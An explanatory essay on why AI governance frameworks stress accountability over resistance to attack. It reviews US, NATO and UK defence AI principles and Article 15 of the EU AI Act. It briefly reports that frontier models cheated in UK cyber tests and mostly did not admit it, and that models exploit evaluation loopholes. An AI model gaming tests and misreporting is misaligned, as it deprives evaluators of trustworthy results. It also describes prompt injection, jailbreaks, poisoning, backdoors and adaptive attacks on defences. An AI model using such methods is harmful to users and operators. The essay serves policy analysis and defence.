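# Why AI governance frameworks emphasize accountability over resistance to deliberate manipulation

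## Accident, attack and accountability: what is being compared

AI governance frameworks are the laws, standards, principles and company policies that set out how organisations should build, test and use artificial intelligence. They include principles for military AI published by defence ministries, the European Union's AI Act, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the safety policies of companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier models. Most of these texts cover accountability at length, meaning the arrangements that determine who must explain, document, correct and answer for what a system does. Many give much less space to whether the system would withstand deliberate attempts to make it fail.

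*Adversarial Attacks* (2023), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, argued early on that regulators were concentrating on unintentional harms such as bias, although deliberate attacks arguably posed the greater threat and had few effective remedies. Three years later, that criticism applies well to some documents, only partly to others, and hardly at all to company policies on theft and misuse.

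Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a misunderstanding alone can leave security out of a rule, when academics ask for "AI safety" regulation without saying that they mean to include attacks, and policymakers from fields that treat safety and security separately write rules about accidents.

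### How an attack differs from an accident

An accidental failure is harm that nobody tried to cause, resulting from error, fault, bias or unfamiliar conditions. In an attack, an adversary deliberately tries to make a system or safeguard fail, and adapts to defences. The adversary may be a person, group, state or AI system.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public formula. If static garbles a few characters, the number no longer matches and the receiver knows something went wrong. The checksum doesn't protect against forgery, because anyone who can alter the message can also recompute the number. For that, the sender needs a message authentication code, which mixes a secret key into the calculation. A checksum that had performed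 very well in years of tests against static would still give no protection from forgery.

Engineers can estimate the rate of accidental failures from past data because ordinary conditions stay fairly stable. That rate is a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the cases where the system fails. Qi and colleagues point out that a fault that chance would trigger once in a million times may be one that an attacker can trigger every time. In their mathematical terms, a developer reduces accidents by choosing the system that minimises the average loss over ordinary inputs. To resist attack, the developer has to minimise the maximum loss that any adversary can inflict, which is a game against an opponent. A system with a very low average loss can still have a very high maximum loss.

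Adversaries can also keep trying. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers against model safeguards at about 50% when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, which they rarely are, that would be roughly 7% per attempt. A tester who tried each attack once would then report that the safeguards blocked about 93% of them.

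Attackers also adapt to defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported that almost none of the older attacks used to test them got through. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences had let through as little as 1% of the attacks in a standard fixed set, but let through more than 95% when the attack adjusted itself to the defence.

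Nasr and colleagues still rated human testers as the most effective source of tailored attacks, but an expensive one. That expense is probably falling. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker, run by a language model, that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds based on the target's responses. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups, it eventually broke every set-up that relied on the target model to protect itself. On conventional hacking, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A cyber range is a simulated network for practising intrusions.

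Qi and colleagues note that training a model to refuse harmful requests still reduces accidental harm, even where a determined attacker can get round it. They also concede that the line between accident and attack is blurred, since people feed hostile inputs to chatbots out of curiosity or for fun, and it is hard to say whether such users count as adversaries. The practical lesson is to report how well a safeguard prevents accidental harm separately from how well it resists attack.

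### A worked example

The bank in this example and its figures are invented.

A bank uses a classifier to read photographed cheques, and the classifier misreads 1 in 10,000 ordinary ones. In a million such cheques, it makes about 100 errors, scattered across customers, amounts and days. The bank can budget for these errors and refund the customers.

Now suppose a fraudster finds one altered cheque that the classifier accepts, and submits it 1,000 times through different accounts. All 1,000 go through. The bank's records show about 1,100 errors in 1,001,000 cheques, so a manager who watches only the average still sees a system that is right 99.89% of the time, even though it is wrong every time the fraudster uses it.

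An attacker may not need long to find the cheque. If failures turned up at random, blind trying would take 10,000 submissions on average, but attackers can use better methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that recent techniques typically fool a classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries, even when the attacker doesn't know how it works inside.

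The obvious remedy is a second detector. Suppose the bank runs two, and each misses 1% of forged cheques. The chance that both miss the same forgery is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it given that the first has. If their errors are independent, that is 1% of 1%, or one forged cheque in 10,000.

A fraudster who crafts cheques to fool the first detector changes both terms. The first detector misses every cheque the fraudster submits, because the fraudster throws away the ones it catches. If 60% of the remaining cheques also fool the second detector, the joint miss rate under attack is 60%, which is 6,000 times the figure in the bank's risk assessment. With three such cheques, the fraudster would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one past both detectors, again assuming the tries are independent.

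| Invented example | Ordinary conditions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | errs on 0.01% of cheques | errs on 100% of reused failing cheques |
| Two detectors, 1% missed by each | both miss 0.01% of forgeries | both miss 60% of crafted forgeries |

The 60% figure is made up, but attacks do transfer between models. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who train a substitute model, craft inputs against it and then use them on the real target. This works because different models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping boundaries between one answer and another. Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, list similarity of architecture among the factors that affect how well attacks transfer. CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September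 2026) reports that attacks researchers found on small, freely downloadable models worked directly on frontier systems.

A second layer of defence helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. In the 2026 evaluation of prompt injection defences, the only one that attackers didn't break was a filter in ordinary application code that checked the model's responses before users saw them. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. A second language model in the same position might have shared the first one's weaknesses.

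### The main kinds of attack

Five terms recur in governance documents and in the research behind them.

- *Evasion* means crafting an input, called an adversarial example, that makes a trained model give a wrong output. It need not be sophisticated. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers whom Vassilev and colleagues cite found 100 adversarial examples, and the attackers had relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.
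- *Poisoning* means tampering with training data or a pre-trained component so that the resulting model misbehaves. In the backdoor variety the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, for instance a small square of white pixels, so a test on ordinary data is unlikely to reveal it.
- *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material a language model reads so that it obeys the attacker. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. Language models have no built-in division between instructions and data, and for that reason he doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely.
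- A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Nasr and colleagues separate it from prompt injection by asking who is working against whom. In a jailbreak the user defies the model's designer; in a prompt injection an outsider subverts what the user wanted.
- *Weight theft* means stealing the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. The holder of stolen weights is in much the same position as someone who has downloaded an open model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes that position: nobody can recall the model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and the developer cannot monitor its use.

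Defences against jailbreaks vary greatly in strength. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Yet AISI also found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. Both findings matter when a document calls for "robust" safeguards, because some safeguards are now much harder to break, but none of those tested was unbreakable.

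### What accountability consists of

In practice, accountability relies on a fairly standard set of tools: named roles, documentation, logs, audits, incident reports and legal liability. At the invented bank, a named executive approves the cheque classifier. A technical file records its purpose, training data and error rate of 1 in 10,000. The software logs each decision, and an auditor checks the bank's practice against the file. If something goes wrong, the bank reports it to a regulator and may have to compensate anyone harmed.

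The bank could have all of these in good order when the fraudster's cheque goes through. The executive has signed, the file is accurate about ordinary cheques, and the audit has found no departures from procedure. Good accountability would let investigators find out afterwards who approved the system and on what evidence. It would not make the classifier harder to fool unless someone had a duty to ask about fraudsters.

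Accountability and resistance to attack overlap in that last condition, most clearly in logging. An attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works, and David C recommends recording enough to spot the failed attempts. He also treats prompt injection as a residual risk, meaning one that remains after safeguards, and stresses that whoever owns the risk must understand that it will remain. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool, and an organisation needs a risk owner to make that judgement.

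Liability is less straightforward. Qi and colleagues compare two companies under US law. One installs no guardrails and its model causes harm, so a court could well find it liable. The other follows best practice, but a user bypasses the guardrails and causes the same harm. The user's act may break the chain of causation, and the company can also argue that the industry has no settled practice for stopping such attacks. Companies may therefore face less legal pressure to prevent attacks that are harder to stop.

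### Five adversaries

Security specialists begin with a threat model, a description of who the adversary is, what they want, what they can reach and what resources they have. Lin and colleagues break a security problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to harm or take it, and a vulnerability that lets them do so. A document can cover one adversary thoroughly and omit another, so it helps to distinguish five adversaries.

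The *outsider who manipulates a system* neither owns nor operates it, and wants it to give a wrong answer. Examples include the job applicant with the doctored CV and the people who tried to fool the face recognition service ID.me. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to trick its identity checks, which US state agencies were using for unemployment claims. People wore masks or held up videos of somebody else. Vassilev and colleagues report that, according to federal prosecutors, one New Jersey man later got fake driver's licences verified while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. This adversary usually uses evasion, poisoning and prompt injection.

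The *thief* wants the model or the data behind it. Thieves include criminal groups, state-backed hackers and employees with a grudge. The system may keep giving correct answers throughout the theft, in which case testing its outputs will not reveal it.

The *misusing customer* has a legitimate account and wants the model to work well on a task the developer has forbidden. This customer typically uses jailbreaks. The harm falls mostly on third parties, and the developer's interests are mixed because the customer brings in revenue but also creates risk.

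Governance documents have the most trouble with regulated organisations that game the rules. Such an organisation might run ten tests and report only the best result, or describe a system so that it falls outside a strict category. It is manipulating the framework itself, which relies on it for most of the paperwork. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and that the pace of development can push them to put speed ahead of risk management. These pressures give developers a motive to game the rules, but they are not evidence that any particular company does so.

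Finally, *the AI system itself* can undermine an evaluation. The same report finds that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI looked for cheating by five frontier models in cyber tests and found it in all five. Most did not admit it when questioned. Many classifications group this behavior with accidents. The International AI Safety Report lists loss of control under malfunctions, and Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives as a safety problem because no malicious person is involved. For the evaluator, though, a model that finds a gap in a test causes the same problem as a human who finds one. In both cases the evaluator has to plan for something that searches for gaps and adapts, and can do so without deciding whether the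 model intends anything.

### Five questions for every document

The same five questions apply to a one-page statement of principles and to a statute of a hundred articles. A single text can give different answers for different adversaries.

1. *Does it name an adversary?* A general duty to manage "risk" may cover attacks on paper and still leave them out in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for medical devices when, in 2014, it had to issue guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Congress followed with legislation in 2022. Qi and colleagues use the episode to argue that rules should mention security explicitly.

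2. *Does its robustness cover intentional causes?* Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for steadiness under natural changes in the data and also for steadiness under attack. Legal texts may narrow the word. In the EU AI Act, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read it, robustness deals with unintentional causes and cybersecurity with intentional ones. A document that uses the word without a definition could mean either.

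3. *Does it require a result under attack, or only a process?* "Test the system against attacks" is a process, and a developer can comply with it and ship a system that failed. A result would be a stated level of resistance. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, shows one way to express it: what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Of the four leading models that FAR.AI tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Breaking either of the other two, Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost less than $300. A bare duty to test would treat all four alike. The case for process requirements is that attacks change faster than rules do, and a fixed pass mark invites developers to prepare for the known test. A sensible document might well ask for both.

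4. *Who checks?* It may be the developer, a customer, a paid auditor or a public body. How the checker works matters as much as who it is. The researchers behind most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had reported near-zero attack success, and nothing suggests they were dishonest. They had mostly used fixed lists of attacks, or generic ones not designed for the defence in question. An outside auditor with the same list would have reached the same conclusion.

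5. *What follows a failure?* After an accident the usual steps are to correct the fault, tell those affected and compensate them. After an attack the operator also has to assume that the attacker will return with a variation, and that others running similar models are exposed to the same method. They need to hear about it quickly. A public report that sets out the working attack in full would also inform the next attacker, so a reporting duty has to settle who receives the details and when.

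## Defence AI principles, 2019 to 2023

Between 2019 and 2023 the United States, NATO and the United Kingdom each published principles for military AI, and the United States wrote a declaration for other countries to endorse. All of these texts clearly cover human responsibility, but most contain little about attempts to make an AI system fail. This is more surprising from defence ministries than from most organisations, because armed forces expect an enemy to jam, deceive and sabotage their equipment. An older American directive on autonomous weapons, by contrast, mentions the enemy throughout.

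### Five principles and their final wording

In July 2018 the US Department of Defense asked the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, to propose ethical principles for its use of AI. The board responded in October 2019 with *AI Principles*, which sets out five principles and explains them in a long supporting document. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted an edited version in a memorandum dated 21 February 2020, and the department published the text in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The department kept the board's five headings but changed the wording under each.

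| Principle | Board's draft, 2019 | Adopted text, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgement and remain responsible for development, deployment, use and outcomes | Personnel use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Minimise unintended bias |
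| Traceable | Technical experts understand the systems, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Relevant personnel understand the systems, with the same kinds of record |
| Reliable | Test safety, security and robustness within a defined domain of use | Test safety, security and effectiveness within defined uses |
| Governable | Detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption; allow shutdown after unintended escalation or other behaviour | Detect and avoid unintended consequences; allow shutdown after unintended behaviour |

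Esper's version is firmer in one respect, because it uses "will" where the board wrote "should". Most of the other edits shortened or generalised the text. Personnel are no longer explicitly responsible for "outcomes". The expectation of understanding a system now applies to all relevant personnel, including commanders and operators as well as technical experts.

The change that matters for attacks is in the fourth principle, where "effectiveness" replaced "robustness". "Robustness" can include resistance to attack, whereas "effectiveness" usually just means that a system does its job. The department's announcement gives no reason for the substitution. The new wording doesn't show that the Pentagon dropped attacks from the list of things to test, because "security" stayed in the same sentence and neither version of the five principles mentioned an attacker.

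The word "unintended", which makes the principles sound like rules about accidents, also came from the board. It appears three times in each version, and in the adopted text it describes bias, consequences and behaviour.

Both versions also limit testing to the uses the department has defined for a system. Such testing can still cover attacks, since the altered cheque in the bank example fell within the classifier's intended use. But testers will find such a cheque only if they set out to make one, and none of the five principles requires them to.

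### What the board wrote about attack

The board's members wrote a good deal about attacks on machine learning systems in the supporting document. They warned of data poisoning and of model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to infer information about its training data, and said both would require new technical solutions. The warning is in a paragraph headed "Data and algorithmic bias", where someone looking for security advice could easily miss it.

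Under "Reliable", the board concentrated on why AI is hard to test. Some systems keep learning after deployment, some have no clear limits on their proper use, and several systems working together can get into more states than anyone could check. The board listed adversarial images and model inversion alongside distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training, so it seems to have taken reliability to cover both natural change and deliberate attack. It also recommended "adaptive red teaming", in which testers act as the enemy and change tactics as they learn about the system. Work by Nasr and colleagues later confirmed that this was good advice.

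The explanation of "Governable" addresses manipulation more directly. The board wanted a catalogue of the ways a system could fail, and its first example was failure from an adversarial attack or manipulation. A footnote adds that "harm" can include damage to the Pentagon's infrastructure, communications or ability to conduct operations. With that footnote, the board's phrase "unintended harm or disruption" covers sabotage fairly naturally. The adopted phrase, "unintended consequences", had no such footnote.

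The board's twelve recommendations were less specific. Two repeat the words "safety, security, and robustness", one in calling for a university research programme and the other for an annual conference. A third, on "novel security aspects of AI", covers deterrence, proliferation and strategic stability. Others call for reliability benchmarks and better testing, but none would require a system to withstand a specified kind of attack before the military used it.

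Such a requirement would have been hard to enforce in 2019. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, had assessed the Pentagon's AI testing at the board's request. It found that the department lacked tools for validating machine learning models and that many AI projects had few or no testing tools. It also reported that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office then promoting AI across the services, was adding red teaming and adversarial AI to its capabilities.

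The board discussed responsibility more fully, describing three layers: the people who design, buy and test a system; the commanders and operators who use it in combat; and the remedies that follow a wrongful act, including military justice and the legal responsibility of the state. It also considered whether some contractors might take more risks because the government indemnifies them against claims from third parties. It did not discuss who should be held responsible when an enemy's interference causes the harm.

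### The adversary in the weapons directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, dealt with enemies in some detail seven years before the board reported. It governs weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, as well as semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

Testing had to ensure that these weapons would work as expected "against adaptive adversaries". The weapons also had to be robust enough to minimise failures that could let unauthorised parties take control. The glossary's definition of failure lists enemy cyber attacks, supply chain infiltration, jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) as causes, alongside human error and software bugs. Training had to teach operators and commanders how enemy action might affect what a weapon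 could do.

One of the 2012 requirements would help against both accidents and attacks. It barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from picking new targets by itself after losing contact with its operator. The rule applied whether a broken radio or an enemy jammer had cut the link.

The board cited this directive's requirement that commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a precedent for its own first principle. The directive's clause about adaptive adversaries comes a few lines below that requirement, but the board left such adversaries out of its principles.

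The directive also helps in interpreting "effectiveness" and "unintended", the two unclear words in the 2020 principles. It required tests of a weapon's "effectiveness" under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions, so a Pentagon tester could reasonably take the word to cover performance against an enemy. It used "unintended engagement" to mean force that hit people or objects the operators had not meant to attack, and enemy action was one possible cause. A drone that follows a forged signal to the wrong building does something unintended in that sense. The 2020 principles can therefore be read to cover enemy attack, but they do not mention it explicitly, as the directive does.

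The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the earlier version that January. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two and noted that the new glossary repeats the list of causes of failure, which includes enemy actions. The revision also added requirements specific to AI. Weapons that use AI must be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing", and testers must check repeatedly that a weapon can survive in contested cyberspace. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if, among other things, it will face substantially different countermeasures, so approval depends partly on what the reviewers assumed about the enemy.

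The department loosened parts of the text in 2023. Testing previously had to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected, the standard set in 2012, but now had to "provide sufficient confidence" that they would. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, called this a softer requirement. The new wording is arguably more accurate, because no test can guarantee performance against an opponent who is still inventing countermeasures, but it also gives officials more room to approve a doubtful weapon. The revised text covers only "realistic and practicable" countermeasures, and it explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. The amount of resistance required depends on each weapon's design requirements.

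The department's 2023 weapons directive mentions adaptive adversaries, but the department's five ethical principles, which the directive reprints two pages later, do not mention adversaries.

The Pentagon had a reasonable defence for not addressing deliberate manipulation in its AI principles. Its announcement presented them as an addition to existing law and policy, meant for the new ethical questions that AI raises, and armies have always had to deal with enemy action. This defence holds for weapons, because the directive addresses the problem there. But the principles apply to both combat and non-combat uses, while the directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber tools and, explicitly since 2023, any system that is not a weapon. Software that identifies vehicles in drone footage could send a strike to the wrong place without being a weapon system itself. General cybersecurity rules may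 protect the network it runs on, but an enemy could fool the software with a painted decoy without touching the network. US defence law began to address attacks on AI more broadly in December 2025.

### NATO, Britain and the Political Declaration

NATO's principles came closest, among the later ones, to joining the two American approaches. Its 2021 AI strategy has six principles, which closely follow the Pentagon's five and add lawfulness. The reliability principle keeps the board's phrase "safety, security, and robustness". A separate part of the strategy warns that states and other groups will probably try to exploit weaknesses in allied AI. Members must strive to protect it from interference, manipulation and sabotage, in line with the reliability principle.

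NATO's strategy thus treats a system that an enemy can easily manipulate as unreliable, while the American principles leave open whether it is. The strategy also recommends security certification for AI, with analysis of specific threats and audits that stress-test the system.

NATO's revised strategy of 2024 keeps the six principles but has less on attacks against NATO's own AI, which the 2021 section addressed. One section has a title about minimising adversarial interference, but most of it covers disinformation, elections, international norms and strategic foresight. Disinformation of this kind uses AI to attack a society, whereas the 2021 section was about attacks on the AI itself. The revision still aims to protect allied AI technology and calls for shared practice on testing and certification, so the earlier work may continue under another heading.

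Britain's principles contain the strongest short statement on security. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", and "demonstrably" implies that somebody must produce evidence. The explanation that follows is thin, with only one sentence on secure systems and a robust approach to cybersecurity, data protection and privacy. It does not mention adversaries or distinguish protecting a network from making a model hard to fool.

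The same ministry listed six key challenges in adopting AI: algorithmic bias, responsibility and accountability, unpredictability, unintended consequences and incentives, effects on people's work, and human control. None of them concerns attack. The ministry required clear lines of responsibility for every system, and said the designated official should not accept responsibility without being satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. A careful official might use this condition to stop the deployment of a system that was easy to deceive, since nobody could really control it, but the policy does not raise that possibility. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) turned the principles into more detailed directions, with guidance on safety and security.

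The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy spread the American wording to many more countries. The United States developed this non-binding text, and states unveiled it in The Hague in February 2023. Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) reported 47 endorsing states that November, and Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported 54 the following March. The declaration calls for tests of "safety, security, and effectiveness" and, like the 2020 principles, refers to unintended bias, consequences and behaviour. It also asks states to minimise accidents, but does not mention enemies who try to make a system fail.

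Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy who helped develop the declaration, later wrote a commentary on it with the law professor Chris Jenks, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They explain that "unintended" is there because some bias is deliberate. For example, an army might want a promotion tool to favour air defence officers or people with language skills. In that paragraph, at least, the word distinguishes unwanted bias from wanted bias, not accidents from attacks.

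The two writers cite the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires as an example of senior oversight. Reviewing officials must check that testing covers possible adversary actions. The declaration calls only for senior officials to oversee high-consequence systems "effectively and appropriately". Endorsing states therefore adopted the general idea of senior oversight without the instruction to consider what an adversary might do.

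Later international talks addressed similar topics. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a commitment to 20 principles. These included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing.

### Five questions put to the defence documents

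| Document | Names an adversary? | Does robustness cover attack? | Result or process? | Who checks? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Only in the explanation | Apparently, in the explanation | Process: testing and assurance | Pentagon testers | Shutdown; legal remedies for wrongful acts |
| U.S. Department of Defense, principles, 2020 | No | No mention of robustness; "security" has no definition | Process | The department; the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center coordinates | Disengagement or shutdown |
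| U.S. Department of Defense, directive, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Both, with no fixed level | Pentagon test director and senior officials | New tests after any change |
| U.S. Department of Defense, directive, 2023 | Yes | Yes, explicitly for AI | Both; the level depends on the weapon | Pentagon test director and senior officials | Monitoring, reprogramming, new tests |
| NATO, 2021 | Yes | Yes, through the reliability principle | Process, including security certification | NATO or national bodies | Disengagement or shutdown |
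| NATO, 2024 | Yes, mainly as a source of disinformation | Unclear | Process | Allied test centres | The 2021 principle still applies |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | No | Unclear | A result, with no stated level | Responsible officials and the Defence Safety Authority | Accident investigation |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | No mention of robustness | Process | Each state's own personnel | Disengagement or shutdown |

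In almost every case the military checks itself. Steene and Jenks stress that the declaration's call for auditable AI concerns a state's own defence personnel and gives outsiders no right to inspect it. The British ministry consulted a panel of outside experts on ethics, but the panel had no decision-making power and took no part in the policy on AI safety. Secrecy has a purpose, since published results could help an attacker. Military testers may also know more than any outsider about real countermeasures. But outsiders cannot tell whether a system passed a demanding test or an easy one.

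The remedy in most of the documents for a system that misbehaves is to disengage it or switch it off. That can limit the damage from an accident, but it is less dependable against an enemy. Nobody has a reason to switch off a model with a hidden backdoor until the trigger appears. An enemy who learns what makes a system disengage can also use that knowledge to take it out of the fight.

The 2023 directive addresses this better. It requires that weapons be monitored after they enter service and that engineers be able to reprogram them quickly, although it has no explicit rule about warning units that use similar weapons. In Britain, the Defence Accident Investigation Branch runs no-blame inquiries into everything that contributed to an accident, including, potentially, accidents involving AI. Its investigators might well be the first to discover that an apparent accident was an attack, but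 the 2022 policy contains no instruction for them to look for one.

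## The EU AI Act: how error and attack were separated

The EU AI Act, signed in June 2024, is a general law on artificial intelligence for the European Union's single market. It excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not apply to the weapons and targeting software that defence principles cover. Most of its detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, decide on public benefits or control safety functions in regulated products. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider (the organisation that develops it or sells it under its own name) must show that the system meets the requirements.

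Unlike the American ethical principles, the Act mentions attackers and lists their methods. Article 15 requires resilience to errors in one paragraph and resilience to attacks in the next. But the duty on attacks is shorter than the duties on accountability, is worded more loosely than the duty on errors, and may not cover attacks by a system's own users. It will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

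### From one heading to two

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, published ethics guidelines with seven requirements. One of them, "technical robustness and safety", covered resilience to attack along with fallback plans, accuracy and reliability. The group's examples of attacks were data poisoning, leaks of the model, and hacking of the underlying hardware and software.

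The Commission kept this arrangement in its White Paper of February 2020, which set out options for a law. In the passage on robustness and accuracy, it called for systems that can cope with errors and inconsistencies and can resist both open attacks and subtler attempts to manipulate data or algorithms.

The Commission's draft law of April 2021 separated errors from attacks. Nolte and colleagues show that it kept errors and faults under robustness and moved attacks to cybersecurity. The draft did not yet set different standards for them. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes the draft's paragraph on errors, which said systems "shall be resilient", and the paragraph on attacks used the same words. The standards began to differ during negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states.

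| | Commission's draft, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for errors and faults | Resilient | "As resilient as possible" |
| Measures against errors | Backups and other technical redundancy as an option | The same option, plus a duty to take technical and organisational measures |
| Standard for attacks | Resilient | Resilient |
| Measures against attacks | Prevent and control | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control |
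| Weaknesses listed | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws | The same, plus model poisoning and confidentiality attacks |

Legislators therefore strengthened both paragraphs, raising the general standard for errors and adding detail on attacks. The additions on detection and response are most useful against an attacker who can keep trying.

Separating the two subjects is reasonable, since a test for accidents shows little about attacks, and giving attacks their own heading makes them harder for a provider to overlook. The disadvantage is that machine learning researchers still use "robustness" for both. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which turns the Act into technical checks, puts adversarial attacks under "technical robustness and safety" alongside data drift and component failures, much as the expert group did in 2019. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025)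 concludes that the Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions are still too vague. A company that orders a "robustness test" could easily receive one that covers only the accidents or only the attacks addressed in Article 15, without knowing which.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's web page *Article 15* reproduces the final text. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life but sets no figure for any of them. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. It does not name cybersecurity, although "any other relevant performance metrics" could cover it. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use.

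Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within the system or its surroundings, particularly from interaction with people and other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures against them, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, providers must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which its biased outputs become its future inputs.

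Paragraph 5 covers attacks. A system must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weaknesses to change what it is used for, what it produces or how well it works. Technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", they must include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (the Act's term for tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks (such as extracting private training data) and model flaws.

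Prompt injection is not on the list, but the general duty in the first sentence is broad enough to cover it. The job applicant who hides instructions in a CV is trying to alter the system's output by exploiting a weakness. A lawyer could also argue that the CV is an input designed to cause a mistake.

Nolte and colleagues read the duty on errors as the stricter one. "As resilient as possible" points to the highest level that a provider can achieve, while protection against attack need only be appropriate. The two uses of "appropriate" in paragraph 5 make this the more natural reading. There is some case for the opposite reading, since a provider could use "as possible" as an excuse by showing that nothing more was feasible, whereas "shall be resilient" sounds like a demand for a result. No court has had to choose between the two readings, because the duty does not apply yet.

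The difference could matter when a single weakness falls under both paragraphs. Suppose a recruitment system keeps learning from recruiters' corrections. Its rankings may drift by accident, because recruiters mostly correct the candidates it already shows them, or because someone has deliberately fed it false corrections. The provider must reduce accidental drift as far as possible, but need only take appropriate measures against deliberate drift. Often the provider won't know which has happened until someone investigates, so it is prudent to apply the stricter standard to the whole learning process.

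### Other gaps in the wording

Nolte and colleagues also found that Article 15 conflicts with older EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt network and information systems. That definition includes accidents such as a flood in a server room, whereas cybersecurity in Article 15 covers only deliberate attacks.

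This could cause practical trouble because the AI Act presumes that a high-risk system certified under the Cybersecurity Act meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. A certification scheme that uses the wider definition might give much of its credit for backups and recovery from outages, which are worthwhile but would not stop the applicant with the doctored CV. Assessors will have to check what each certificate covers.

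They also point out that organisational measures appear in the paragraph on errors but not in the paragraph on attacks. This is an odd omission, since much of the defence against poisoning is organisational rather than a technical solution in the ordinary sense. A provider has to decide who may edit the training data, check where pre-trained components came from, and make sure that no single employee can change both the data and the tests.

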